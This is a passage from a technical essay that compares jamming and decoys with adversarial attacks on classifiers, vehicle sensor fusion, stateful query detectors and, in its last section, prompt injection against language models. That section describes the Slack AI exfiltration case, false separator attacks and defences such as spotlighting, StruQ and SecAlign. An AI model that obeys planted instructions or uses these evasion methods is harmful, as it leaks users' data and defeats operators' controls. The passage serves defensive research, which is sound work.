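| Detector the attack was built against | Fools a network that inspects the image | Fools a network that inspects the classifier's internal values | Fools a statistical test on the classifier's last hidden layer |
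|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Internal-value network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Statistical test | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The statistical test adds very little to either of the two network detectors, because attacks that evade them almost always evade it too. The two networks are more useful together, since each stops about half of the attacks built against the other.

However, even detectors with nothing in common would add little protection against an attacker who knows them all. If n linear detectors have weight vectors at right angles, a perturbation along one vector doesn't affect the other detectors, so the attacker has to add n separate perturbations. If beating each detector requires a perturbation of length e, the sum has length √n × e by Pythagoras' theorem. Power is proportional to length squared, so beating three detectors requires three times the power of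 beating one, or 4.8 dB more. In the JTIDS example, three layers gave 42 dB because the jammer did not know the patterns.

Later researchers tried larger and more varied combinations. *ATHENA* (2020) describes a system that trains each network on images transformed in a different way, then combines the networks' answers, for example by majority vote. The paper argues for using many networks because two or three transformations rarely work against every attack.

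Voting helps only if an attack fools fewer than half of the networks on average. If an attack fools each of 25 networks independently 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 15% of the time, but if that rate rises to 60%, the majority is wrong 85% of the time. At the transfer rates measured between similar medical models, voting would therefore help the attacker.

Other designers train the members of an ensemble to behave differently. In 2019, Tianyu Pang and colleagues trained networks to favour different wrong classes, so that an attack would be less likely to push them all towards the same one. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated 13 published defences, including this ensemble, and bypassed all of them. Diversity can also make an ensemble look stronger than it is, because opposing gradients can stall a standard attack, as they did in Dbouk and Shanbhag's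 tests.

In published tests of layered safeguards on language models, adding layers likewise made attacks harder, but attackers who planned for the whole combination could still get through.

### One object that fools two sensors

A camera and a lidar seem to make better separate layers than two image classifiers, because they measure different things. Stickers that change an object's colours barely affect a lidar, and the lasers used to deceive lidars had not been shown to fool a camera's detector. Developers of self-driving systems therefore regarded sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, as a general defence, since a sensor that was not under attack could correct the other.

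An object's shape determines where a lidar's pulses land and how the object looks in a photograph, so a single change to the shape can affect both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues simulated both sensors' views of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, and adjusted each object's surface until the camera's detector and the lidar's detector both missed it. Points on the surface moved by about 3.4 cm on average.

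They tested the objects in 100 recorded driving scenes, using detectors from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. Both detectors found the unaltered objects every time, but missed the altered cone and bench in every scene and the altered toy car in at least 91%. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the result depended on the chosen shape, not merely on surface damage. Because neither detector reported the object, no rule for combining their reports could have recovered it.

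Physical tests gave similar results. The researchers printed a 75 cm cube and drove a lidar around it on a real road. The detector found the cube in one of 108 frames, but found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. To test the two sensors together, the researchers put a small printed cone on a miniature road. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while the system found an ordinary cone at 19. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one in all 100. The researchers did not test the complete attack on a full-sized car. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, but objects built for one pair of detectors also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time.

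Cao and colleagues tried several defences. Smoothing the inputs reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without affecting detection of ordinary objects, and retraining one camera detector on altered objects reduced it to 69%. They suggested adding radar or more cameras, but noted that an object's shape also affects radar.

In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) needed only the detectors' final outputs, rather than full knowledge of the detectors, and used up to 800 queries per object. They inserted simulated pedestrians into recorded scenes and tested a camera detector and a camera-lidar detector. The table compares the share of pedestrians that both detectors missed with the share expected if their misses were independent.

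| Simulated pedestrian | Camera detector misses | Camera-lidar detector misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Altered at random | 14% | 35% | 5% | 14% |
| Altered to fool the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 18% | 20% |
| Altered to fool the camera-lidar detector | 15% | 87% | 13% | 14% |
| Altered to fool both | 68% | 96% | 65% | 64% |

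For ordinary pedestrians, the two detectors behave like separate layers. Attacks on one transfer fairly weakly to the other. An attack aimed at the camera detector raises the camera-lidar detector's miss rate from 20% to 23%, and an attack aimed at the camera-lidar detector raises the camera detector's miss rate from 5% to 15%. But an attack aimed at both raises the rate at which both miss a pedestrian from 1% to 64%. Low transfer therefore does not show that a combination is secure, because a joint attack does not depend on transfer. Nearly every randomly altered pedestrian that the camera detector missed also escaped the camera-lidar detector, probably because some alterations produced figures that no longer looked much like people. The two detectors also share a camera, so they are not fully separate.

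### How the sensors are combined

The designer of a car with two sensors has to choose whether to make it harder for an attacker to hide real objects or to create false ones. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an object, the attacker has to interfere with both sensors to hide a real object but only one to create a false one. If the car brakes only when both sensors report the object, the reverse is true. A majority vote among three sensors resists both attacks, provided that the attacker can affect only one sensor.

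Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish late fusion, which combines the finished reports of separate detectors, from early fusion, which combines the sensors' data before detection. They reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few had tested fusion. They also point out that the fusion logic is a new target for attack.

An attacker can target a system that combines camera and lidar by giving one sensor false data that the other does not contradict. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so a false lidar object directly in line with a real car can match the camera image. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that a 2022 attack of this type by Hallyburton and colleagues compromised all eight algorithms tested, including some that used both camera and lidar. An attacker can also give both sensors matching false data.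 In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), such attacks created a false vehicle in 176 of 200 attempts and succeeded in 342 of 400 attempts overall.

Some systems that combine data from several sensors can be defeated by attacking just one. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes patches that hide a vehicle from camera-lidar systems by attacking only the camera, although the lidar supplies most of the information about distance.

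*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence in five camera-radar systems, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. Strong vertical blur in the camera images, which an attacker can cause by disturbing the camera's stabiliser with sound, lowered detection scores by about 25% and multiplied distance errors by two to five. Removing 70% of the radar points changed detection scores by less than 3% and distance errors by about 4% at most.

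The systems' resistance to radar attacks is only partly reassuring. Zhou and colleagues explain that detection systems often use the camera to propose objects and then discard radar points that match none of them. This removes many false radar points, but it also prevents the radar from restoring an object the camera has missed. A car with such a system therefore has only one layer of defence against attacks that hide objects, even though it has two sensors.

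### When layers count as separate

Multiplying the layers' miss rates is justified only if someone has measured how the layers fail together under attack. Testing each layer alone cannot reveal a shared weakness, and neither can testing with ordinary problems such as fog or a dirty lens.

Transfer, or how often inputs that beat one layer also pass the others, is the easiest thing to measure. The tester attacks each layer separately and tries the successful inputs on the rest, as He and colleagues did. High transfer shows that a layer adds little, but low transfer is only a reason to keep testing, because Li and colleagues' joint attack worked on detectors with little transfer between them.

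The tester then has to attack the complete system, including the rule that combines the layers, with an attack that takes all of them into account, and compare the power, materials, queries or time it needs with what is needed to beat the best single layer. The defender gains something if beating the second layer requires another transmitter or a different kind of decoy, but little if it requires only a slightly different pattern on the same sticker. Comparing the joint miss rate with the product of the individual rates is not enough, because misses can look independent even when the defence has failed. For pedestrians altered to fool both detectors, the product was 65% and the measured joint rate was 64%.

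Those results apply only to the attacks tested. If the layers have not been tested together, a defender can safely assume only that the combination misses no more attacks than its best layer would miss alone. Even that assumption requires testing the best layer against an adaptive attack.

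## What the attacker learns, and how fast each side adapts

An attacker has to find out how a defence responds in order to plan around it. Jammers usually get very little feedback, because they have no access to the enemy receiver's output. Someone attacking an online classifier gets an output for every input and can use it to choose the next input.

### Jamming without feedback

Torrieri (1978), in *Communication Warfare*, notes that a jammer ordinarily cannot tell whether the jamming is working. But if a radio changes frequency when jamming disrupts it, an enemy who notices the change knows that the jamming worked and can follow the radio to its new frequency. Torrieri therefore suggests changing frequency periodically, whether or not the radio is being jammed, so that the enemy cannot infer from a change that the jamming worked.

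Infrared jammers also work "open loop", as White puts it. A passive missile emits nothing that would reveal how its seeker is reacting, so the jammer sweeps its flashes through the known range of seeker frequencies. During part of each sweep, the flashes coincide with the aircraft's own signal and make the aircraft look brighter, which usually lets a missile detect it from farther away. If the jammer is too weak to upset the tracking, the aircraft may be worse off than with no jammer.

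### The time limit on a follower jammer

A follower jammer does get some feedback, because it can hear which frequency a hopping radio is using. It then has to get its own signal to the receiver before the radio moves on. U.S. Army (1978), a technical report on frequency hopping, gives the condition:

(d₂ + d₃ − d₁) / c + T_p < η × T_h

Here d₁ is the distance from sender to receiver, d₂ from sender to jammer, and d₃ from jammer to receiver. The speed of light is c, the jammer's processing time is T_p, and the time the radio spends on each frequency is T_h. The fraction η depends on the receiver. If each hop carries one bit and the receiver reads it halfway through the hop, η is ½, because jamming that arrives later has no effect.

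*Performance of a low-latency repeater jammer implemented on an SDR*, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), reports a fastest reaction time of 1.48 microseconds. The table gives the formula's results for a jammer with that reaction time and an η of ½.

| Hops per second | Time on each frequency | Longest detour (d₂ + d₃ − d₁) | Farthest position directly behind the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
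| 1,000 | 1,000 µs | 149 km | 75 km |
| 10,000 | 100 µs | 14.5 km | 7.3 km |
| 100,000 | 10 µs | 1.1 km | 0.5 km |

The jammer can work only from inside an ellipse with the sender and receiver at its foci. If they are 10 km apart and hop between frequencies 10,000 times a second, a jammer level with the midpoint of the link can be up to 11.2 km to the side. Above about 338,000 hops per second, the jammer is too slow at any position.

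FFI tested its jammer against a radio making 10,000 hops per second and found the jammer more efficient than one that spreads noise over the whole band. But the test had no propagation delay, which is the most favourable case for the jammer, and a more complex jammer would react more slowly.

Many military radios send several bits on each frequency before hopping to the next, so a jammer that arrives late can still damage the rest of the hop. *Analysis of repeater jamming of a slow frequency hopping radio* finds that jamming a short part of each hop is highly effective. *Ultra-CAN* (2026) studies a drone link with eight channels that sends data in bursts of 10 microseconds. A jammer that sweeps the channels blindly hits one burst in eight. Suppose a jammer that follows the radio needs two bursts to react and then jams until the next hop. It hits 14 of 16 bursts if the radio stays on each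 channel for 16 bursts, half of them if it stays for four, and none if it stays for two.

Even when a follower's signal arrives in time, the attacker does not know how strong it is at the receiver, and too much power can help the receiver. A U.S. Army report analyses a follower that retransmits whichever of the radio's two tones it detects. The copy may cancel the original if the two are about equally strong, but a much stronger copy makes the correct tone easier to detect. For a signal 13 dB above the noise, the report's formula gives an error rate of 4.5% when the copy and signal are equally strong, 0.002% without jamming, and 0.0001% when the copy is four times as powerful as the signal.

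Noise on the same frequency is a safer choice for a jammer that cannot check the result. It causes errors in 1.8% of bits at its best power and still in 1.0% at four times that power.

### An answer to every query

A black-box attacker on a classifier can measure the effect of every attempt. This feedback matters because random guessing almost never works in high dimension. Suppose the attacker chooses at random whether to brighten or darken each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image. If the gradient is spread evenly over the values, the random pattern reaches at least a tenth of the best possible alignment with the gradient only about once in 70 million tries.

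Query attacks build up the right pattern piece by piece instead. Some use the scores that a model returns, but others need only the label:

1. Choose a direction, meaning which values to brighten and which to darken, and find the smallest step in that direction that changes the label.
2. Reverse the direction for one block of values, and check whether a smaller step now changes the label. If it does, keep the reversal.
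3. Continue with smaller blocks until the step fits within the perturbation budget.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves both the starting direction and the choice of blocks. The attack starts from a pattern based on the coarse and fine detail in the image, which requires no queries. It then reverses whole patches of that pattern instead of cutting across them. With changes limited to about 13 brightness steps, it fooled a standard ImageNet network on 62–66% of 200 photographs within 100 queries, and on 95.5–97.5% within 1,000. HopSkipJump, an older label-only attack, succeeded on 15% and 20.5% respectively. Against four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's, the new attack typically needed 10 to 20 queries.

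Hiding the scores therefore gives little protection, and a limit on queries has to be very strict to matter. With a limit of 100 queries per image, this attack would still succeed on nearly two thirds of images, and an attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

An attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter risks a ban each time the filter recognises it, but loses little when the filter accepts a harmless one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes an attack that keeps the risky queries to about 1,000 in every 10 million. At ten queries a second, 10 million queries take more than 11 days. A service needs a limit on total queries, which would stop this attacker, and a limit on recognised violations, which would do more against one in a hurry.

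### Detectors that compare queries

Query attacks submit many slightly different versions of the same picture, which gives defenders a pattern to detect that a single adversarial image does not. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for such sequences. A network summarises each query, and the system compares the summary with those of earlier queries from the same account and bans the account if too many are close. The paper also tested the defence against an adaptive attacker who disguises queries, for example by rotating or shifting them, which it called query blinding. It found that the defence held.

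*Blacklight* (2020) criticised that detector for being slow and for missing attackers who use several accounts. Blacklight rounds each image's pixel values, computes short fingerprints from segments of the image, and compares them with those of all recent queries from every account. It rejects any query that matches an earlier one too closely. No attack succeeded in its designers' tests, and they estimated that an attacker who waited for the records to be cleared each day would need about three years.

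In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) introduced a better attack that uses the detector's rejections. Each rejection shows that two queries were too similar. The attacker first adjusts the spacing between queries until the detector rejects only a tolerable share, then runs an ordinary attack with that spacing and redraws any query the detector rejects. The table gives some of the results, including two for other detectors of the same kind.

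| Detector and data | Attack | Ordinary version succeeds | With query blinding | Adapted to rejections | Average queries when it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Gradient estimated from scores | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | Gradient estimated from scores | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | Square Attack | 0% | 25% | 84% | 173 |
| PIHA, ImageNet | Labels only (SurFree) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
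| IIoT-SDA, malware | Labels only (HopSkipJump) | 0% | 1% | 100% | 985 |

The extra queries would cost between $1 and $18 on commercial services. Ordinary attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time against the 2019 detector, which bans accounts, if the attacker switched to a new account after each ban. These attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts.

Making the detector stricter did not stop the attack. When Feng and colleagues changed Blacklight's threshold so that it also rejected queries that were less alike, the attack spaced its queries further apart and still succeeded more than 63% of the time. False alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, or from 2,000 to 9,000 a day for a service that handles a million images daily. Some customers would be affected more than others. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that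 such a detector may flag a series of stills from a security camera as an attack.

This attacker learns from a rejection, as a jammer learns from a sudden change of frequency. Radio designers made the change uninformative. A classifier could similarly return an ordinary-looking but misleading answer instead of a refusal, but some honest users would then get wrong answers.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a defence that disrupts score-based attacks and can trap them in dead ends. The paper also tests the defence against an adaptive attacker who sometimes accepts a worse result to escape. The defence did worst against this attacker, but still matched the best earlier method. However, the test covers only one way of escaping, and the designers of the 2019 detector had also tested an adaptive attack of their own before Feng and colleagues found a stronger one.

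Attacks that need very few queries leave less for a detector to find. Liu and colleagues report that the detector Blacklight caught none of their attacks. Monitoring also doesn't help if the attacker has a private copy of the system. Someone who buys a car can show its camera altered signs in a garage, and the manufacturer may never see the images.

### Testing seekers against flares and jammers

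Each side can also get feedback from its own tests before a fight. White describes three ways to test a countermeasure against a missile. In a captive test, engineers mount a real seeker in a van or under an aircraft and record its signals while the target aircraft releases flares. The scene is real, but the seeker does not close in on the target as it would in flight. A simulation includes the approach, but is only as good as its models of the aircraft, decoy and missile. Live firing is the most realistic test, but it is rare because it is the most expensive.

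White says that when a seeker tries to reject flares, testers have to establish why a flare worked or failed. If the seeker followed the flare, they need to know whether its rejection logic switched on and, if not, why. If the seeker stayed on the aircraft, the logic may have worked, or the flare may have been too dim to attract any missile.

Live firings of the American Redeye missile in the early 1970s showed what can happen without such an explanation. Redeye used conical scan, which in theory a jammer on the aircraft cannot defeat. Yet a jammer on a target drone made 17 missiles miss. The testers switched it off for the 18th shot, and the missile hit. The result raised hopes that jammers could defeat conical-scan missiles in general.

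Seventeen misses in 17 shots give 95% confidence that the jammer made at least 84% of Redeyes miss under those conditions. But the wide misses came from an overloaded stage in Redeye's electronics that other missiles did not have. Redeye also worked at shorter wavelengths, where a jammer can more easily outshine the aircraft. Later conical-scan missiles missed less often and by smaller distances. More shots at Redeye would have made the result more certain without revealing that it depended on features specific to Redeye.

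### Testing defended models

Researchers who test defended classifiers have made similar mistakes. They usually measure accuracy under a fixed attack such as PGD. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that this figure depends heavily on how the tester sets up the attack. Gradient masking can also make a defence appear strong by hiding the gradient while leaving the weakness in place.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unstable. Replacing the troublesome steps with smooth approximations, or averaging over the randomness, broke six of these defences completely and one partly. The original attacks had failed because they could not follow the gradient, just as Redeye had failed because of one overloaded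 circuit.

They also listed checks for spotting a faulty test. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step. An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one who sees only outputs. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably flawed. The checks take little effort and serve the same purpose as White's questions about flares.

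By 2020, designers commonly tested their own defences against adaptive attacks. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 13 defences, most of which had been tested this way. They chose the 13 as instructive examples, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. Their main lesson was that a tester has to work out how each defence functions and design an attack for it, because no standard method broke all 13.

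AutoAttack made careless testing less common. According to *Auto-ART*, when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they retested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than reported in all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) borrows a method from privacy research in which the tester plants special examples during training and uses them as worst-case probes. It reports systematic weaknesses that standard tests do not show.

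Research on language models repeated the pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that a defence tested only on a fixed set of attacks should not be called robust. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study in which attackers bypassed 12 language-model defences and another in which they bypassed all eight they tried. In its own tests, the attacker knows how the defence works, but not the model's weights, and has up to ten rounds to improve each attack. Ten rounds is few compared with the thousands of queries used in attacks on image classifiers, so a defence that passes could still fail against an attacker given more rounds.

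Retesting defences takes expert time, which has limited how many are retested. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can break published image defences on their own. If an agent could do this reliably, designers could use it to run adaptive tests before publication with little expert time, and attackers could use it afterwards.

### How long a repair takes

Finding a weakness matters less if the other side can repair it quickly. White says that air forces usually develop countermeasures against weapons already in use, and too often lose aircraft before the new equipment arrives. In Afghanistan, the Soviet Union first faced the SA-7b, an old Soviet design that flares easily defeat. In 1986 the United States supplied Stinger missiles, and Soviet losses rose sharply. The Soviet Union sped up its flare programme, but until it had fitted dispensers to its aircraft, it could protect crews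 only by flying at night or at high altitude, where bombing was inaccurate.

Software helped radar jammers adapt faster, but for a long time they were still too slow. Aircraft carry a library of known radar signals with a prepared response to each. In 2016 C4ISRNET, a defence news site, quoted the head of the US research agency DARPA saying that protection against an unfamiliar signal could take weeks, months or even years. Specialists had to record the signal, analyse it in a laboratory and program a response. DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme aimed to do this in flight. The system would isolate the new signal, create a jamming signal, and judge from the radar's behaviour whether the jamming was working. The last step would give the jammer some of the feedback it normally lacks, but a radar that varies its behaviour at random would make that feedback harder to interpret.

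A classifier's owner can retrain it much faster than an air force can develop a flare, but query attacks are faster still. Full retraining of one keyed ImageNet model took about 15 hours. At ten queries a second, the longest attack in the table of detectors takes about 18 minutes on average, so an attacker could complete about 50 such attacks in those 15 hours.

Suppose the attacker always needs a time A to find a new attack, the defender then needs a time D to repair the system, and each starts when the other finishes. The defence holds for this share of the time:

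A / (A + D)

If the attack and the repair each take two years, as they might with missiles and flares, the defence holds half the time. If the attack takes 18 minutes and the repair takes 15 hours, it holds 2% of the time. The formula also assumes that every repair works, which is optimistic for a classifier because the old attack may transfer to the retrained model. Changing the spreading code, by contrast, repairs a radio link at once.

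*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes this imbalance for language-model agents. An attacker revises the prompt after each failure, while the usual defence keeps no record of the attacks it has blocked or missed. The paper proposes a defence that keeps learning from them. Such a system could reduce D from hours to minutes, but some of its training data would come from the attacker. An attacker could send harmless requests that resemble attacks until the system started refusing ordinary users, so the owner would still have to check what it learned.

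### Drones that steer by camera

The war in Ukraine has brought jamming and machine vision together in one weapon. An operator usually flies a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera, and the radio link weakens just when accurate steering matters most. Suppose the operator is 5 km from the target and transmits 1 watt, and a 10-watt jammer stands beside the target. With equal antennas and nothing in the way, J/S at a drone x km from the target is:

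J/S = 10 × ((5 − x) / x)²

A drone's control link with a jamming margin of 20 dB fails 1.2 km from the target. At 100 metres, the jamming-to-signal ratio is 44 dB. This is the reverse of burn-through, because the drone flies towards the jammer and away from its own transmitter.

One answer to jamming is to do without radio. Torrieri wrote in 1978 that communication through optical fibres is nearly invulnerable to jamming, and by 2025 both sides were flying drones that unreel a fibre behind them. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break. The other answer is to let the drone finish the attack alone. The operator marks the target on the screen, and onboard software follows it in the camera image. At 30 metres per second, the drone covers the last 1.2 km in 40 seconds.

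Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are field estimates, not results of a controlled trial, and crews may have used the drones with autonomous navigation on easier targets. In July 2025 Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. The size of the order shows demand, but the claims that the kits resist jamming and follow moving targets come from Auterion itself.

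Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 shows how far claims and outside estimates can differ. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials told Reuters that up to 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Ukraine's security service also said drones that lost their signal continued under AI control. It did not publish how many did so or how many of those hit anything, so the raid provides little evidence about visual guidance.

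A drone that steers by camera uses a passive sensor, and jamming its radio no longer stops it. The defender has to change what the camera sees, with smoke, nets, camouflage or dummy vehicles. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Like the stickers on a stop sign, the tyres cover familiar features with an unfamiliar pattern. Video from the June 2025 raid showed drones striking bombers with tyres on their wings, but human pilots were flying at least some of the drones, so the video does not show whether the tyres would defeat an automatic system.

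Designers can respond as they did with heat seekers, by making the software also check for features that a cheap dummy lacks, such as heat or movement. A dummy with a heater and a motor costs more, which is a gain for the attacker even if some dummies still work. To improve the software, however, its makers need to know why a drone missed. Close to the ground, hills and buildings often cut off the video in the last seconds, and the operator may not see whether the drone hit a tank or a wooden copy. The soldiers who built the copy can inspect what is left of it. Unless a second drone films the strike, the defender may learn more from it than the attacker does.

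## Marking trusted text for language models

A language model, a network trained to continue text, is in one respect easier to protect than a camera's classifier, because its operator writes part of its input. The operator is a cooperating sender who can mark the genuine instructions, or mark everything else as untrusted, and keep the mark secret from outsiders.

### Instructions and data in one stream

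Applications usually combine the operator's instructions, the user's request and outside material, such as emails or web pages, into one stream of tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the outside material and the model follows them. Fortune (2025) reports that soon after OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser, security researchers used a few words hidden in a Google Doc to change the behaviour of the browser's AI agent.

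*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on Slack AI, which answers questions by searching a company's messages. The attacker posts an instruction in a public channel that nobody else has joined. When a colleague later asks Slack AI about something confidential, the search retrieves both the private message and the attacker's post. The model follows the attacker's instruction and adds a link containing the confidential text to its answer. Clicking the link sends that text to the attacker.

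A planted instruction may be harmless in itself. A request to transfer fifty dollars is routine if it comes from the account's owner and an attack if it comes from a stranger's email, so the model needs information about the text's source. If the planted text reads exactly like a genuine request, the model cannot distinguish the two without a mark of where each came from, just as a receiver without a key cannot distinguish a real codeword from a jammer's imitation.

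Early telephone networks, like language models, carried control signals and content on the same channel. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) recall in *StruQ* that early payphones signalled the end of a call with a 2,600 Hz tone on the voice line. Hobbyists made free calls by producing the same tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box, and telephone companies eventually moved control signals to a separate channel. According to Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, common language models have no straightforward way to do the same, so most defences mark the text within the shared stream.

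### Random separators

The simplest mark is a pair of separators around the untrusted text, with an instruction not to obey anything between them. An attacker who knows the separators can write a false end marker and continue as if the untrusted part were over. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a system that tries to prevent this by picking a pair at random for each request. However, the pool of 84 pairs is public, so an attacker could include many of them in one message.

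Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generate a new pair of separators for each request instead. Each separator contains 96 unpredictable bits, so a guess is right about once in 8 × 10²⁸ tries. A leaked separator is useless to an attacker on the next request. The model needs no special training because the prompt specifies which separators apply, whereas a keyed image classifier has to be retrained for each new key.

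Dorzhiev and Liu tested the method on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. An attack that split its instruction into several parts succeeded in 87% of runs with the pool and 13% with new separators. An urgently worded message, disguised by replacing letters with digits, succeeded in 88% of runs with the pool and 38% with new separators. On a DeepSeek model, the disguised message succeeded in 45% and 38% of runs respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

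No separator leaked in any of these runs, and the disguised message was the same regardless of the separators. Better secrecy therefore cannot explain the drop from 88% to 38%, which probably comes from the form of the new separators. The attack still worked 38% of the time without any knowledge of the secret, which shows a limit of the method.

A separate detector could add a layer of defence. Dorzhiev and Liu tested three detectors on 15 attacks. One missed the disguised message, so adding it would leave the 38% unchanged. Another caught that message and missed only one of the other attacks. The third caught all 15 but also flagged 6 of 20 harmless inputs.

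### Marks throughout the text

A separator marks only the ends of the untrusted text. Hines and colleagues group separators with two stronger kinds of mark under the name spotlighting. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole text as a spreading code runs through every bit. Encoding converts all the untrusted text to another form that large models can decode, such as base64, which represents data with 64 ordinary characters.

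The datamark can be a secret that changes with each request. Five characters drawn from a set of 30 give 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible marks. Hines and colleagues also suggest placing the marks at random positions, because a message without spaces would otherwise go unmarked.

Encoding needs no secret, but a poor choice of encoding can help the attacker. If the system swaps each letter for another in a known way, the attacker can apply the reverse swap to a message beforehand, and the system will turn it back into plain text. Hines and colleagues recommend base64. Ordinary text encoded this way can produce only some letter combinations and no spaces, so it is hard to make the output read as an instruction. They call base64 a one-way transformation, but it is easy to reverse.

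| Method | Model and task | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | GPT-3.5, summaries | about 50–60% |
| Separators | GPT-3.5, summaries | about 30% |
| Datamarking | GPT-3.5, summaries | 3.1% |
| Datamarking | GPT-3.5, questions about a document | 8.0% |
| Datamarking | GPT-4, questions about a document | 1.0% |
| Encoding | GPT-3.5, summaries | 0.0% |
| Encoding | GPT-3.5, questions about a document | 1.8% |

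Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy on ordinary language tasks. Encoding reduced it greatly, though GPT-4 could handle most encoded text. Both models date from 2023, and all 1,000 test documents contained variations of one simple attack, which told the model to answer with a single keyword.

Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests a version that inserts a mark every eight characters, and attributes its effect mainly to the marks breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the attack. If so, spotlighting is more like the random transformations that disrupt adversarial images than like a spreading code, and an attacker can search for wording that survives the marks.

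### Training on separate channels

A mark explained only in the prompt relies on skills the model already has. Developers can instead train a model to treat marked parts of its input differently. StruQ puts the operator's instruction and the untrusted data in separate parts, divided by special tokens that only the operator's software can insert. An attacker may know the whole format but cannot produce the tokens, because a filter deletes any text that would turn into one. The filter repeats until it finds nothing more to delete, because deleting one such string could join the text on either side into another.

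The model then has to learn to follow instructions in one part of the input and ignore them in the other. Chen, Piet and colleagues left at least half of the training examples unchanged. In the others, they added a second instruction to the data and kept the answer to the first instruction as the correct one. Some of these examples also contained false separators and a false answer, to make the first task look finished.

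After this training, the success rate of hand-written attacks on two small models fell from as much as 96% to at most 2%. Attacks that another language model wrote and refined still succeeded 9% and 36% of the time, and attacks that used the target model's gradient succeeded 58% and 56% of the time. Quality scores for ordinary answers changed by about one percentage point at most.

SecAlign separates its input as StruQ does, but it also trains the model against the answer the attacker wants. StruQ's training only raises the probability of the right answer. In a classifier with ten classes, raising one probability leaves less for the other nine, but a language model can produce a vast number of answers, so the attacker's may remain likely even after the right one becomes more probable.

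Let p(y) be the probability that the model assigns to an answer y, and p₀(y) the probability before this training. SecAlign defines r(y) = β × log(p(y) / p₀(y)), with β = 0.1, and minimises:

loss = −log σ(r(right answer) − r(attacker's answer))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both r values are zero, so the loss is 0.69. If the attacker's answer becomes a billion times less likely and the right answer's probability stays the same, the loss falls to 0.12.

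| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

The table shows how often the strongest attacks tested by Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues succeeded. SecAlign did not reduce the quality of ordinary answers. Like adversarial training for images, it trains the model to respond correctly to attacked inputs, but it uses simple prepared attacks instead of searching for the worst one at each step. That search would be too slow for training because a gradient attack takes more than 30 minutes per example.

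The good results against stronger attacks therefore depended on the training generalising to attacks it had not included. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published language-model defences with attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

### Why a mark is not a code

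A spread-spectrum receiver correlates the incoming signal with a spreading code, so jamming that lacks the code mostly cancels, whatever the jammer sends. A language model has no fixed operation that cancels unmarked text. It has learned to give the mark some weight, but it also gives weight to the wording, which the attacker chooses.

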